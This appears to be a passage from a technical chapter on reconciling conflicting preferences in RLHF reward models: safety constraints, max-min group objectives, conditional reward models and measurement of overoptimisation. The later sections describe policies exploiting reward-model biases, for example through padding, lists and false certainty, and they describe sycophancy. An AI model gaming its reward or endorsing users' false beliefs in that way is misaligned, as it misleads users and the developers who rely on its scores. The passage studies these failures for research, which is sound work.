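The weight is hard to set, however. Suppose A leads by 0.8 on helpfulness and B by 1.0 on safety. With β at 0.1, a safety weight of 0.35 multiplies the odds of A over B by more than 5, while a weight of 0.55 multiplies the odds of B over A by almost 7. Even with equal weights, the objective with the more consistent labels has more influence, because Bradley-Terry gaps are wider where annotators agree more. A sum also lets a large gain on one objective offset a serious failure on the other, even if the policy got that gain by finding a way to inflate the score.

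Meta trained Llama 2 with two reward models and switched between their scores instead of adding them. The policy received the safety score if the prompt was tagged as safety-related or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Under this rule, a high helpfulness score can't make up for a dangerous answer. But helpfulness doesn't affect the reward on a tagged prompt, so a bare refusal can score as well as advice to call a pharmacist. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) groups Llama 2 with the methods that need someone to set the balance between helpfulness and safety by hand.

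### A limit on harm

Safe RLHF replaces the weight with a limit. One model scores helpfulness, r, and another scores harmfulness, c, which the researchers call the cost. In the form given by *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), the policy maximises

E[r] − β · KL, subject to E[c] ≤ τ

where τ is the limit. Annotators say which of two answers is more harmful and also label each one safe or unsafe. The second label gives the cost score a meaningful zero, with positive scores for unsafe answers.

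Training then maximizes r − λc, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. Once the answers are safe enough, λ falls, so training puts relatively more weight on helpfulness.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of RLHF on Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, collecting fresh labels each time and adding attacks on the model from the second round. Crowd workers judged 53 per cent of the original model's answers harmful, against 2.5 per cent for the final one. In human comparisons, the final model also gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which on the usual scale means beating the original about 89 and 80 per cent of the time. Annotators agreed more often when they judged the two objectives separately, on 69 per cent of helpfulness labels and 67 per cent of safety labels, compared with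 62 per cent when they gave a single overall verdict.

The researchers also tested seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, and all of them did worse than Safe RLHF in GPT-4 evaluations. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, in theory, a fixed weight equal to the final λ has the same optimum, so a finer search between 1 and 5 might have found a weight that matched the result. The multiplier clearly removes the need for that search.

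The limit applies to the average cost, which can hide bad answers. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which is below a limit of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and adds a high-confidence test for this. Later variants constrain the whole distribution of costs, or apply the trade-off during generation without changing the model's weights. All of them still depend on the cost model. In the third round of Dai and colleagues' experiment, the cost model misclassified the safety of about one test answer in seven, and training a policy to be helpful can push it toward such answers.

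### The worst-off group

If the conflict is between groups of people, the developers can train a reward model for each group and improve the policy for whichever group is doing worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, write the objective as

max over π of [ min over groups u of E[r_u] − β · KL ]

The method doesn't require annotators to be grouped in advance, but it does require a record of which choices came from the same person. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats. *MPO* (2025) points out that maximising the minimum is the same as maximising a weighted sum with whichever weights are least favourable to the policy.

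The experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model show how pooling preferences fails a minority. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, it predicted 72 per cent of the majority's choices and 42 per cent of the minority's, which is worse than guessing.

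The evidence for max-min training as a remedy is thinner. On three datasets, it beat the starting model in 56 to 60 per cent of comparisons by the second group's standards, while pooled training with a ten-to-one group ratio did so in 45 or 46 per cent. However, the max-min runs appear to have used groups of equal size. Compared with pooled training on equal groups, the advantage is only 2 to 8 percentage points, measured on just 50 test prompts. GPT-4 both simulated the annotators and judged the results. The simulated annotators separated cleanly into two groups after four rounds of sorting, which real annotators may not do.

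A deeper difficulty is deciding which group is worst off. Adding 10 to every score from one group's reward model changes none of its predictions, but that group would then never have the lowest score. Developers have to choose a common zero, such as each group's average score for the SFT model's answers, and the outcome depends on that choice. Shirali and colleagues proved more generally that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum gives the same combined ranking for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. Max-min also gives the group with the lowest score complete control of the next update, even if that group is only 1 per cent of the population.

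Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measure each group against the best fixed mix of answers for that group, which avoids comparing scores between groups. Their method matches the D(s) limit for all groups at once, even when groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group got about 93 per cent of its benchmark (a distortion of 1.08), compared with 78 per cent (1.28) under Nash learning. The method gives different answers to different people, so the system must know each user's groups when it replies. Choosing among four coffees is also far simpler than choosing among all possible replies.

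### A spread instead of a single score

The methods so far require the developers to know what the conflict is about, or at least who gave each label. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model for cases where they know neither. It predicts a distribution of scores for each answer, such as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The predicted probability that A beats B is

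Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread suggests that people, or objectives, disagree about the answer. (An ensemble of reward models, a common defence against reward hacking, instead measures uncertainty that comes from limited data.)

The researchers tried this on HH-RLHF, in which half of the labels concern helpfulness and half harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The answers themselves explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for helpfulness data alone, 77 per cent for harmlessness data alone and 53 per cent for the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture shows that the method can detect the conflict without being given the objective behind each label.

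They then ranked answers by the bottom 1 per cent of each distribution instead of the mean, which penalises answers that some annotators would strongly dislike. They tested this by measuring how often a reward model preferred a harmful reply when the prompt was a jailbreak, which is designed to get around safety training.

| Reward model | Prefers harmful reply (%) | Accuracy on helpfulness (%) |
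|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Single score, harmlessness data | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Single score, both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Distribution, both, ranked by mean | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Distribution, both, ranked by bottom 1% | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The gain comes from the cautious ranking, since the same model did worse than a single-score model when it ranked replies by their mean scores. The experiment scored stored replies and did not train a policy, so it didn't test whether the benefit survives optimisation. The spread is hard to estimate. A 60/40 split between two answers fits a gap of 0.36 between their mean scores if both standard deviations are 1, but it fits a gap of 1.8 equally well if both are 5. Only comparisons with other answers can distinguish these two cases. Ranking by the bottom of the distribution also treats every dispute as a danger, which would push a chat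 model towards bland replies on politics or religion.

### Matching the rule to the conflict

Even if we knew people's preferences perfectly, we would still have to choose a rule for combining them. Suppose the painkiller question has a third answer, which briefly explains the danger and sends the user to a pharmacist. The values below are invented and use the same scale for everyone, and people always choose the answer they value more.

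| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Comparisons won | Average value | Value to worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3 | −6 | 60% | −0.6 | −6 |
| Cautious | −2 | 5 | 40% | 0.8 | −2 |
| Combined | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.6 | 0 |

Pooling picks the full answer, averaging picks the cautious one, and max-min picks the combined one. Choosing among these methods means deciding whose preferences count and for how much, which more data can't settle. This decision is easiest to miss with pooling, which weights every comparison equally and so gives an annotator who labels twice as many pairs twice the influence.

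For small differences of taste, such as layout, pooling is usually good enough because the minority loses little. Developers should watch β so that a 60 per cent preference for bullet points doesn't result in bullet points in every reply. A weighted sum suits objectives that trade off gradually, like brevity and completeness. Developers should first put the scores on a common scale, then have people judge policies trained with several weights.

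A constraint makes sense where some harm is unacceptable whatever the gain, and where annotators broadly agree on what counts as harm. If they disagree about that too, the cost model pools their votes and the constraint has the same 60/40 problem. For the painkiller question, a majority might label both answers safe. The constraint would then not affect the choice between them, so it would not help the cautious 40 per cent.

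Max-min and group benchmarks suit stable groups with a lot at stake. Whoever defines the groups decides whom these methods protect, and people whose needs match no group are left out. When the source of a conflict is unknown, a distributional model is most useful for finding prompts that people should review before anyone trains a policy on the model's scores.

Each of these rules either produces one reward for everybody or requires the system to know who is asking. The setting often provides much of that information. A hospital's tool for nurses and a public chatbot can reasonably answer the painkiller question differently, and a conditional reward model can learn to score the same answer differently in each setting.

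## Training one reward model to follow different conditions

A conditional reward model computes r(x, y, c) instead of r(x, y), where c is the condition. It might score the full painkiller answer 2 for the hospital's tool and 0 for the public chatbot. In COOL RLHF, c is a system prompt (text that a developer places before a conversation) for the question's domain. Later designs use other conditions, such as descriptions of a person, examples of that person's choices, and written principles.

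### How COOL RLHF builds and uses the model

Llama 2's developers handled conflicting preferences with separate reward models. In *InternLM2 Technical Report*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2024) use a single reward model, partly because they say extra models make training slower and more expensive. Their PPO set-up already runs four models of the same size: the policy, the critic, the frozen reference and the reward model.

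The reward model starts from the SFT model, as is usual. Since the SFT model could already follow many kinds of instruction, the reward model was expected to follow instructions about scoring too. Its training data contains up to 2.4 million preference pairs from dialogue, article writing, poetry, summarisation, coding, mathematics and formatted output, with different system prompts for different kinds of data. The model takes as input the system prompt, the question and one answer, followed by a special end token, and its output at that token is the score. Training makes only one pass over the data to prevent overfitting.

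During policy training, the developers put a suitable system prompt before each question and answer in the reward model's input, but not in the inputs of the policy, critic or reference model. This works as long as the domain is clear from the question. A request to fix a loop is obviously about code, so the policy can learn to meet the coding standard on coding questions without a prompt that names the domain.

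### A loss that concentrates on hard pairs

The training data contain many easy pairs, and Cai and colleagues wanted to keep the model from overfitting to them. They multiplied the usual Bradley-Terry loss by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right answer:

loss = −(1 − 2 · max(0, P − 1/2))^γ · log P, with γ = 2

P is the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded choice. They call this a focal ranking loss, after a similar loss in image recognition.

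| P | Usual loss | Factor | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.916 | 1 | 0.92 |

The pair at 0.4, which the model gets wrong, counts about 9 times as much as the easy pair at 0.9 under the usual loss and over 200 times as much under the focal loss.

When annotators are evenly split between answers A and B, the focal loss makes the model favour one of them. If the model predicts 0.5, the loss is 0.69 for every label. If it predicts 0.6 for A, the loss is 0.33 for labels preferring A and 0.92 for those preferring B, an average of 0.62. The minimum is at about 0.61 for either answer. For a 60/40 split, the minimum is at about 0.65, which corresponds to a gap of 0.63 between the scores instead of 0.405. With β at 0.1, the best policy would then multiply the odds of the majority's answer by more than 500, compared with 58 under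 the usual loss. However, the focal loss understates large majorities, turning 90/10 into about 80/20. It suits mathematics, where a hard pair usually has a right answer, better than questions on which people disagree.

A second term keeps scores between −5 and 5. For each score r, the developers add

0.02 · −(log(r + 5) + log(5 − r))

This penalty barely changes in the middle of the range, rising by 0.02 between scores of 0 and 4. It becomes steep near the limit, with a slope of 0.02 at 4, 0.2 at 4.9 and 2 at 4.99. Because the penalty is lowest at 0, it also fixes the level of the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves open. The developers can then keep their PPO settings when they replace the reward model, which COOL RLHF does in each round. The penalty applies only while the reward model trains, so the scores of new answers can still fall outside the range.

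### What the conditions added

Cai and colleagues measured the effect of the system prompts by training a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the mixed data with and without them. The table gives the percentage of test pairs each version ranked correctly.

| Test set | Without conditions | With conditions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful-base | 73.26 | 75.10 | 1.84 |
| Anthropic helpful-online | 64.45 | 66.98 | 2.53 |
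| Anthropic harmless-base | 72.48 | 73.19 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI summaries | 68.25 | 75.37 | 7.12 |
| Stanford SHP (Reddit replies) | 69.24 | 75.76 | 6.52 |
| PRM800K (mathematics) | 72.11 | 77.18 | 5.07 |

Cai and colleagues use the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness to introduce the method, but the gains are smallest on the three sets that cover it. Those sets do contain a real conflict, since UltraRM, an open reward model trained for helpfulness, ranked only 37.02 per cent of the harmless-base pairs correctly, worse than guessing. But the mixed-data model reached 72.48 per cent there without any conditions. The conversations probably gave it enough information to apply the right standard, since many of the harmlessness conversations are attempts to provoke a harmful reply.

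The condition helps most where the standard for a good response is harder to guess. Reddit voters reward different things in a reply than paid annotators do, and a good summary omits detail that would improve a chat answer. A system prompt that identifies the task lets the model apply the right standard. This may be enough for a developer who mainly wants to train on many datasets at once, but it doesn't reconcile people who disagree.

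Cai and colleagues write that a single model can handle contradictory preferences without losing accuracy, but their ablation does not compare it with separate models trained for each domain on the same data. They also did not test the model with the wrong system prompt. A model that learned to treat any system prompt as a sign of, say, curated data might show some of the same gains.

Conditioning on the domain cannot capture disagreement between people over the same prompt. In the painkiller example, the 60 annotators who want the full answer and the 40 who want the cautious one are all labeling a medical conversation, so the reward model gets identical inputs for both groups. It therefore still pools preferences within each domain, and the loss used here exaggerates narrow majorities.

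### Conditions that reverse a preference

To represent such disagreements, a reward model must rank the same two answers differently when the condition changes. For *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built a dataset in which the correct ranking always reverses with the condition. For example, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer begins with nutrition and history, the other with the effect on pizzeria sales. The first is better if the student is writing for a nutrition class, and the second is better if the student is preparing for a business competition. GPT-4 Turbo generated the data, and people agreed with its labels on at least 95 per cent of a small sample.

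Without the condition, every model scored about 50 per cent, as the design requires. Existing models did fairly well when the condition was a short criterion. A 7-billion-parameter reward model built on Mistral, an open language model, chose correctly 86.7 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 Turbo did so 90.1 per cent of the time. When the condition was a story about the user's situation, their accuracy fell to about 75 per cent. The researchers then trained the Mistral model further on about 34,000 pairs, including many reversals, which raised its accuracy to 98.5 per cent with criteria and 96.2 per cent with stories.

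On Preference Bench, another test set, adding conditions raised the same trained model's accuracy only from 91.3 to 91.9 per cent. Most pairs there have the same better answer with or without the condition. The small gain in COOL RLHF's ablation could therefore mean either that the reward model ignored its conditions or that it followed them perfectly on pairs that didn't need them. Only pairs whose ranking should reverse when the condition is added can distinguish these explanations.

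High accuracy on one kind of reversal doesn't guarantee that a reward model will follow other instructions. Pitis and colleagues prompted reward models to look for bad examples and rate poor answers higher. On pairs from Chatbot Arena, a model that followed this instruction would disagree with the visitors' choices most of the time. UltraRM still agreed with 71.9 per cent of them, down from 77.1 per cent without the instruction. The Mistral model that had scored 98.5 per cent on reversals agreed with 51.8 per cent, so the unusual instruction disrupted its preferences without reversing them.

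Conditions can also describe people. Pitis and colleagues wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose answers as each of those users would. Their trained model predicted 52.8 per cent of the choices without a profile and 80.3 per cent with the right one. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from a user's earlier choices, accuracy was 63.7 per cent after two choices and 76.2 per cent after 32. A developer could infer profiles in the same way for annotators 2 and 5 in the sorting example, who both kept choosing caution. But the simulated users followed their profiles far more consistently than people follow their own preferences, so a profile inferred from 32 real choices would probably be less accurate.

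### Finding the part of a profile that matters

Real users have many preferences, few of which bear on any one question. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu et al., 2025) tested whether reward models can pick out the relevant ones. It combined 18 sets of values, taken from respondents to the World Values Survey, with 16 style combinations, such as brief, warm and easy to read. A full profile contained about 200 statements about values and four about style. For each of 24 questions, GPT-4o wrote replies that leaned towards opposite values. The researchers then had these rewritten in each style, which produced 165,888 comparisons.

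The best of six models chose correctly 42 per cent of the time with no profile and about 75 per cent with a full one. With only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99 per cent, partly because the researchers kept only the conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when given just those statements. Still, the full profile always contained the information needed to choose correctly, and the best model chose wrongly about a quarter of the time. Adding irrelevant statements to a condition can therefore reduce accuracy, even if they are true.

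Ghate and colleagues also had models choose between an answer that matched the user's values but was written in the wrong style and one that had the right style but was further from the user's values. When they weren't told which mattered more, the models chose style more often, by 33 percentage points on average. They still favoured style when the profile contained four statements about values and four about style, so the long list of values wasn't the only cause. Someone who wants brief, warm religious advice might get brief, warm advice from a secular viewpoint.

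Without a profile, five of the six models favoured long answers. This matters for reward hacking because a conditional reward model uses the same weights for every condition. If it overrates length in general, the policy may be able to raise its score by writing more in every domain, including those where the condition specifies short answers. Separate reward models can also share a bias, but a bias in one doesn't necessarily appear in the others.

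### Example choices as conditions

Some preferences are easier to show than to describe. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) give the reward model a set of earlier comparisons and train it to score new answers by the standard those choices imply. They call the method variational in-context reward modelling (ICRM).

For each answer, the model outputs a utility u and a confidence s. The predicted probability that people prefer the first answer of a pair is μ = sigmoid(u₁ − u₂), as in Bradley-Terry. The two confidences determine how sure the model is of that probability. In technical terms, the model predicts a Beta distribution with mean μ, which becomes narrower as the confidences rise. The loss rewards a high probability for the recorded choice and penalises distance from a uniform distribution, with a weight of λ/N when the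 condition contains N examples. For a single pair, the loss is lowest at

μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

With λ at 0.1, this gives 0.917 for one example and 0.994 for 16. Under the usual loss, the best μ for a single recorded choice is 1, so the score gap can keep growing. The result only limits how confident the reward model becomes about its training labels. Hong and colleagues present it as a guarantee against overoptimisation, but a policy could still find answers that score higher than they should.

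On RM-Bench, a standard test of reward models, ICRM averaged 60.5 per cent with one example and 70.8 per cent with 64. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 70.2 per cent with no examples. ICRM's benefit is therefore flexibility rather than higher accuracy. When the researchers reversed the labels in the examples to favour the more harmful or dishonest answers, ICRM followed the reversed standard up to 89 per cent of the time. Changing the mix of answering and refusing examples moved the model gradually from one to the other, so developers can set the balance between helpfulness and caution without retraining.

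Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, got a much less encouraging result from ordinary reward models that read examples. They reversed the labels on a user's earlier choices without changing the text. The new labels described someone with opposite tastes, so the predictions should have changed, but only 14 per cent of the initially correct ones did.

The examples did affect the models' training. On one dataset, adding them raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on its training data from 48 to 97 per cent, but its accuracy on new data was only 53 per cent. It had apparently learned to recognise users by their earlier questions without learning which answers they liked.

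The remedy that Wang, Zhao and colleagues propose writes each example into the model's weights. For every earlier choice, it changes one weight matrix in several layers by

η · v · (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

where k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the preferred and rejected answers, v is a direction associated with high reward, and η sets the size of the change. New answers that resemble the preferred one then score higher. Swapping the labels swaps k⁺ and k⁻, so the change has the opposite sign and the model cannot overlook it. With this method, 78 per cent of predictions changed after a swap, and the small Qwen model's accuracy on new data rose from 53 to 75 per cent.

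The two papers disagree less than 89 and 14 per cent suggest, partly because one figure is accuracy on reversed labels and the other is the share of predictions that changed. The setups also differed. Hong and colleagues used models with 3 or 4 billion parameters and a clear shared standard such as safety, while Wang, Zhao and colleagues used models with 0.5 or 1 billion and simulated individual users. Model size is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Hong and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same examples with the usual loss. Given 32 examples, its choices deviated from the mixture of labels it had been shown by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for ICRM. A reward model apparently has to be trained to use the labels in the examples it is shown.

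### Written principles

In *RLBFF*, NVIDIA's Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that, like COOL RLHF's, reads an instruction along with the question and answer and outputs one number. The instruction is a written principle that names the standard directly, such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information". The model predicts whether the answer satisfies the principle, and the score is log P(yes) − log P(no).

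The principles came from written feedback by more than 7,000 annotators. A language model extracted about 1.2 million judgements from this feedback, such as "code readability: no". The researchers kept a principle only if both of the other annotators who reviewed the answer had mentioned something similar, which left about 100,000. This filter removes mistakes but also removes concerns that only one person had. If two annotators praised the painkiller answer's completeness and a third worried about a confused reader, the filter would remove the third annotator's concern.

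The new model scored 83.6 per cent on RM-Bench, against 78.5 per cent for a Bradley-Terry model trained on similar data. On PrincipleBench, which tests specific qualities such as clarity and lack of repetition, it scored 91.6 against 89.5 per cent. Principles made the model much less susceptible to attractive formatting. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where a plain correct answer is compared with a longer and better formatted wrong one, it scored 80.5 against 64.2 per cent. It did worse on the easy part, where the correct answer is also the better formatted one, scoring 85.5 against 89.2 per cent.

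Part of the lead comes from the researchers choosing a suitable principle for each category of test question, since an ordinary reward model can't use these principles. When they used "accuracy of information" for every question, the score fell to 81.9 per cent on RM-Bench and from 76.3 to 70.9 on JudgeBench, which consists of difficult questions with correct answers. In normal use, a person or a system has to choose the principle for every prompt.

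In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles by hand and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reason about them before ranking several answers. On 50 principles not used in training, the model ordered 81.9 per cent of pairs correctly, against 67.4 per cent for a version trained and tested without principles. Older reward models with a single fixed standard scored between 63 and 71 per cent. Four large language models supplied the labels for both training and testing, so the result partly measures how well the model imitates them, though people checked the test rankings.

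Yu and colleagues also trained a chat model using a single long principle: refuse harmful requests, rarely refuse harmless ones, and refuse gently while offering alternatives, in a stated order of priority. Training used 2,000 prompts and no new preference labels. Afterwards, the model refused slightly fewer safe requests and offered alternatives more often when it did refuse. For a developer with clear rules on the painkiller question, this method is far cheaper than commissioning comparisons. The method depends on the reward model applying the principle as its writers meant it, including to the unusual answers that the chat model produces during training.

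### Showing the condition to the policy

Neither COOL RLHF nor *RLBFF* gives the policy the condition. This is harmless if each question always comes with the same condition, but if the condition depends on who is asking, the policy can't learn to answer each group differently. Suppose the reward model scores the full painkiller answer 1.4 higher than the cautious one for nurses and 0.9 lower for the public, and training uses each condition half the time. The policy receives the same question in both cases, so it learns from the average reward, which is 0.25 higher for the full answer. With β at 0.1, the odds of the full answer rise by a factor of about 12. If the SFT model gave both answers equally often, the trained policy would give the full answer 92 per cent of the time, to nurses and the public alike.

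The solution is to put the condition in the policy's input as well, so that it can learn a different answer for each setting. SteerLM (Dong et al., NVIDIA, 2023) does this without reinforcement learning. Developers score example answers for qualities such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity, then fine-tune the chat model to produce answers that match the scores in its input. Users can then ask for different scores. Rewards-in-Context (Yang et al., 2024) similarly puts the scores of several reward models into the prompt and uses supervised fine-tuning. With either method, a single policy can cover many compromises between objectives.

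A conditioned policy needs the right condition every time it replies, and anyone who can edit the condition can change its behaviour. If users can switch off the cautious standard by saying they are nurses, it protects only those who don't think to say so. A condition that the operator sets for the whole product is harder to abuse.

The policy also has to ignore irrelevant conditions. *PairPref* (2026) tests this for preferences stored in a chat model's memory. It pairs each stored preference with the same request in two situations, and the model should use the preference in only one of them. The main score is the difference in use between the two situations, so a model that always or never uses the preference scores zero.

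### Writing, assigning and swapping conditions

Whoever writes a condition decides how to settle the conflict between preferences. Existing collections of criteria come from people, language models, or both working together, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). For a medical chatbot, clinicians and patients should at least approve the wording. Language models can draft variants and look for cases that the condition doesn't cover.

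A condition should be worded so that it settles the conflict it was written for. "Be helpful and safe" doesn't settle how to answer the painkiller question, but "the reader is a registered nurse; give limits and danger signs in full" does. Yu and colleagues found that principles with clear priorities and structured rules gave better results. Annotators should see the condition when they compare answers, since otherwise each will imagine a different reader and the labels will not match the condition.

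Even a carefully written rubric can be a poor guide once a policy trains on it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a policy trained on written rubrics gained 5.5 points on those rubrics but lost 28.1 points on criteria from physicians, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. With a judge from the same family as the training reward, the gain was larger (17.7 points) and the loss smaller (8.2 points). A developer who used only the second judge would have badly underestimated the loss.

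Next, each prompt needs a condition. For stored data, the source usually determines it. For example, every pair from a summarisation dataset gets the summarisation prompt. For new prompts, developers can use the product's setting or a classifier. Cai and colleagues say only that they add "appropriate" prompts. The condition should depend on the question and the setting, never on the answer being scored. If a classifier read the answer too, the policy could learn to make a medical reply look like fiction to get a more lenient condition.

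Pitis and colleagues give a bound that separates the reward model's error under the true condition from the error caused by assigning the wrong condition. The error in the predicted gap between two answers' scores is at most the model's error under the true condition plus the difference between its predicted gaps under the true and assigned conditions. Suppose nurses value the full painkiller answer at 1.6 above the cautious one, and the reward model predicts a gap of 1.4 under the nurse condition, an error of 0.2. If the classifier wrongly assigns the public condition, where the predicted gap is −0.9, that adds 2.3. Better comparisons would barely reduce the total error in this case, so the developers should improve the classifier.

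The swap test checks whether the reward model uses its condition at all. Developers keep the question and both answers fixed, change the condition, and see whether the ranking changes when it should. The test needs some pairs whose ranking should reverse and some whose ranking should stay the same. The invented loan question from the sorting procedure is an example of the second kind, since £300 is the right figure for everybody.

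| Pair | Condition | Better answer | A's lead, model 1 | A's lead, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkillers | Nurses | A | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Painkillers | Public | B | −0.9 | 0.8 |
| Loan interest | Nurses | A | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Loan interest | Public | A | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Model 2 hardly uses the condition and still gets three rows out of four right. If the condition should reverse the preference in only one pair in ten, a similar model could reach 95 per cent accuracy. Developers should therefore report accuracy on those pairs separately.

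Three variations catch other faults. If rewording the condition changes the ranking, that suggests the model is reacting to particular words. Removing the condition shows the model's default, which users will get whenever the condition has no effect. Adding true but irrelevant statements tests whether the model can find the relevant one, the problem that Ghate and colleagues measured.

A wrong condition is harder to spot, because the reward model will still score the answer confidently, but by the wrong standard. Developers can have people assign conditions to a few hundred prompts by hand and compare these with the automatic ones. Where the two differ, developers can score several of the policy's answers under each condition and count how often the top answer changes. The mistakes matter little if it rarely changes, but if it often does, the affected prompts should stay out of policy training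 until someone has corrected their conditions. If the reward model itself fails the swap test, the most direct remedy is to add training pairs that appear under two conditions with opposite labels, which worked for Pitis and colleagues.

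## Measuring how far a policy exploits its reward model

A reward model can pass the swap test and still be a poor target for training. The test uses stored answers, while training searches for whichever answers score highest. That search favours answers the reward model overrates and moves the policy towards answers unlike any in the comparisons.

### Why a high score misleads

Suppose the quality of the SFT model's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best-scoring of 16 answers then scores 1.97 above the average answer but is only 1.58 better. The other 0.39 is overrating. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. The genuine share of the gain is

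Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

which here is 1/1.25, or 80 per cent, whatever the number of samples. With N at 1,000, the chosen answer scores 3.62 above average and is 2.90 better. The score promises too much, but quality still rises with it.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy changes. Suppose the answers in the comparisons run from 50 to 400 words, and the longer ones usually won because they told the reader more. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher. When the policy starts writing 1,500 words, the data has no answers of that length to contradict the rule. Gao and colleagues expect failures of this type to explain most of the decline they measured, and in other experiments they saw policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Both effects are examples of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure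 stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

A reward model can also misjudge answers similar to those in its training data. It learned to give the opening "Your safety comes first" a bonus from ordinary answers in that data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) gives misleading correlations and unfamiliar answers as the two usual explanations for exploitation.

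### Common forms in chat

Length bias is the best-known bias in reward models, and its direction has become harder to predict. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each question had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). An older model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards longer answers, sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

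All five models also penalised hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 per cent on average. When both answers were wrong, the models gave the one without the hedge a higher score. A policy trained on these scores can increase its reward by sounding certain, whether or not it is right.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared such biases with people's choices. The researchers rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then had people, four reward models and three general language models choose between the versions. The models chose the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time and the wordier version 60.1 per cent of the time. Across five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the models' choices conflicted with the majority choice of three people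 in 39.4 per cent of cases.

The reward models' strongest bias was toward lists, but they conflicted with people on only about 15 per cent of the list pairs, because people mostly liked the lists too. They conflicted with people more than half the time on jargon and vagueness. Some of this conflict comes from the human votes, since three people with no real preference still produce a majority, and any reward model would disagree with about half of those majorities. The bias toward lists can still cause trouble in training, when a policy learns to use them in answers where nobody wants them.

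Agreement with the user is harder to count. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, roughly half the time, but the language-model judges chose them 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Developers who replace annotators with such judges may add a bias the annotators did not have. Written principles do not reliably prevent sycophancy. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used preferences from Gemma, an open Google model, guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, yet the reward fitted to those preferences gave sycophancy a positive weight. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was sycophantic.

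Stock phrases change from one generation of models to the next. In *SlopBench* (2026), the median model used "delve", once the most notorious example, no more often than people did in emails, essays and chat. It used product-launch language such as "elevate" at least three times as often as people did in essays. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) found that the most common Spanish sentence opener for marking a turn in a story appeared in the output of all 20 models tested, and the most common French one in 19. Telling models to avoid clichés sometimes made the repetition worse, in one case raising it from 32.5 to 53.8 per cent.

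The evidence that reward models cause these habits is mixed. Baldo and colleagues watched "Okay" spread during training on a preference reward, which is direct evidence that the reward caused that habit. Most other studies look only at finished models. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), which studies the "not X but Y" construction, describes RLHF as the most likely cause, but the work it cites on overused words found only that the pattern was consistent with RLHF playing a role. Models could also share phrases because they learn from each other's output.

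### The gold-reward experiment

Finding the point at which quality starts to fall requires measuring it many times during training. Human judgements at every step would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy with PPO or best-of-N, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

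The proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold reward followed

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

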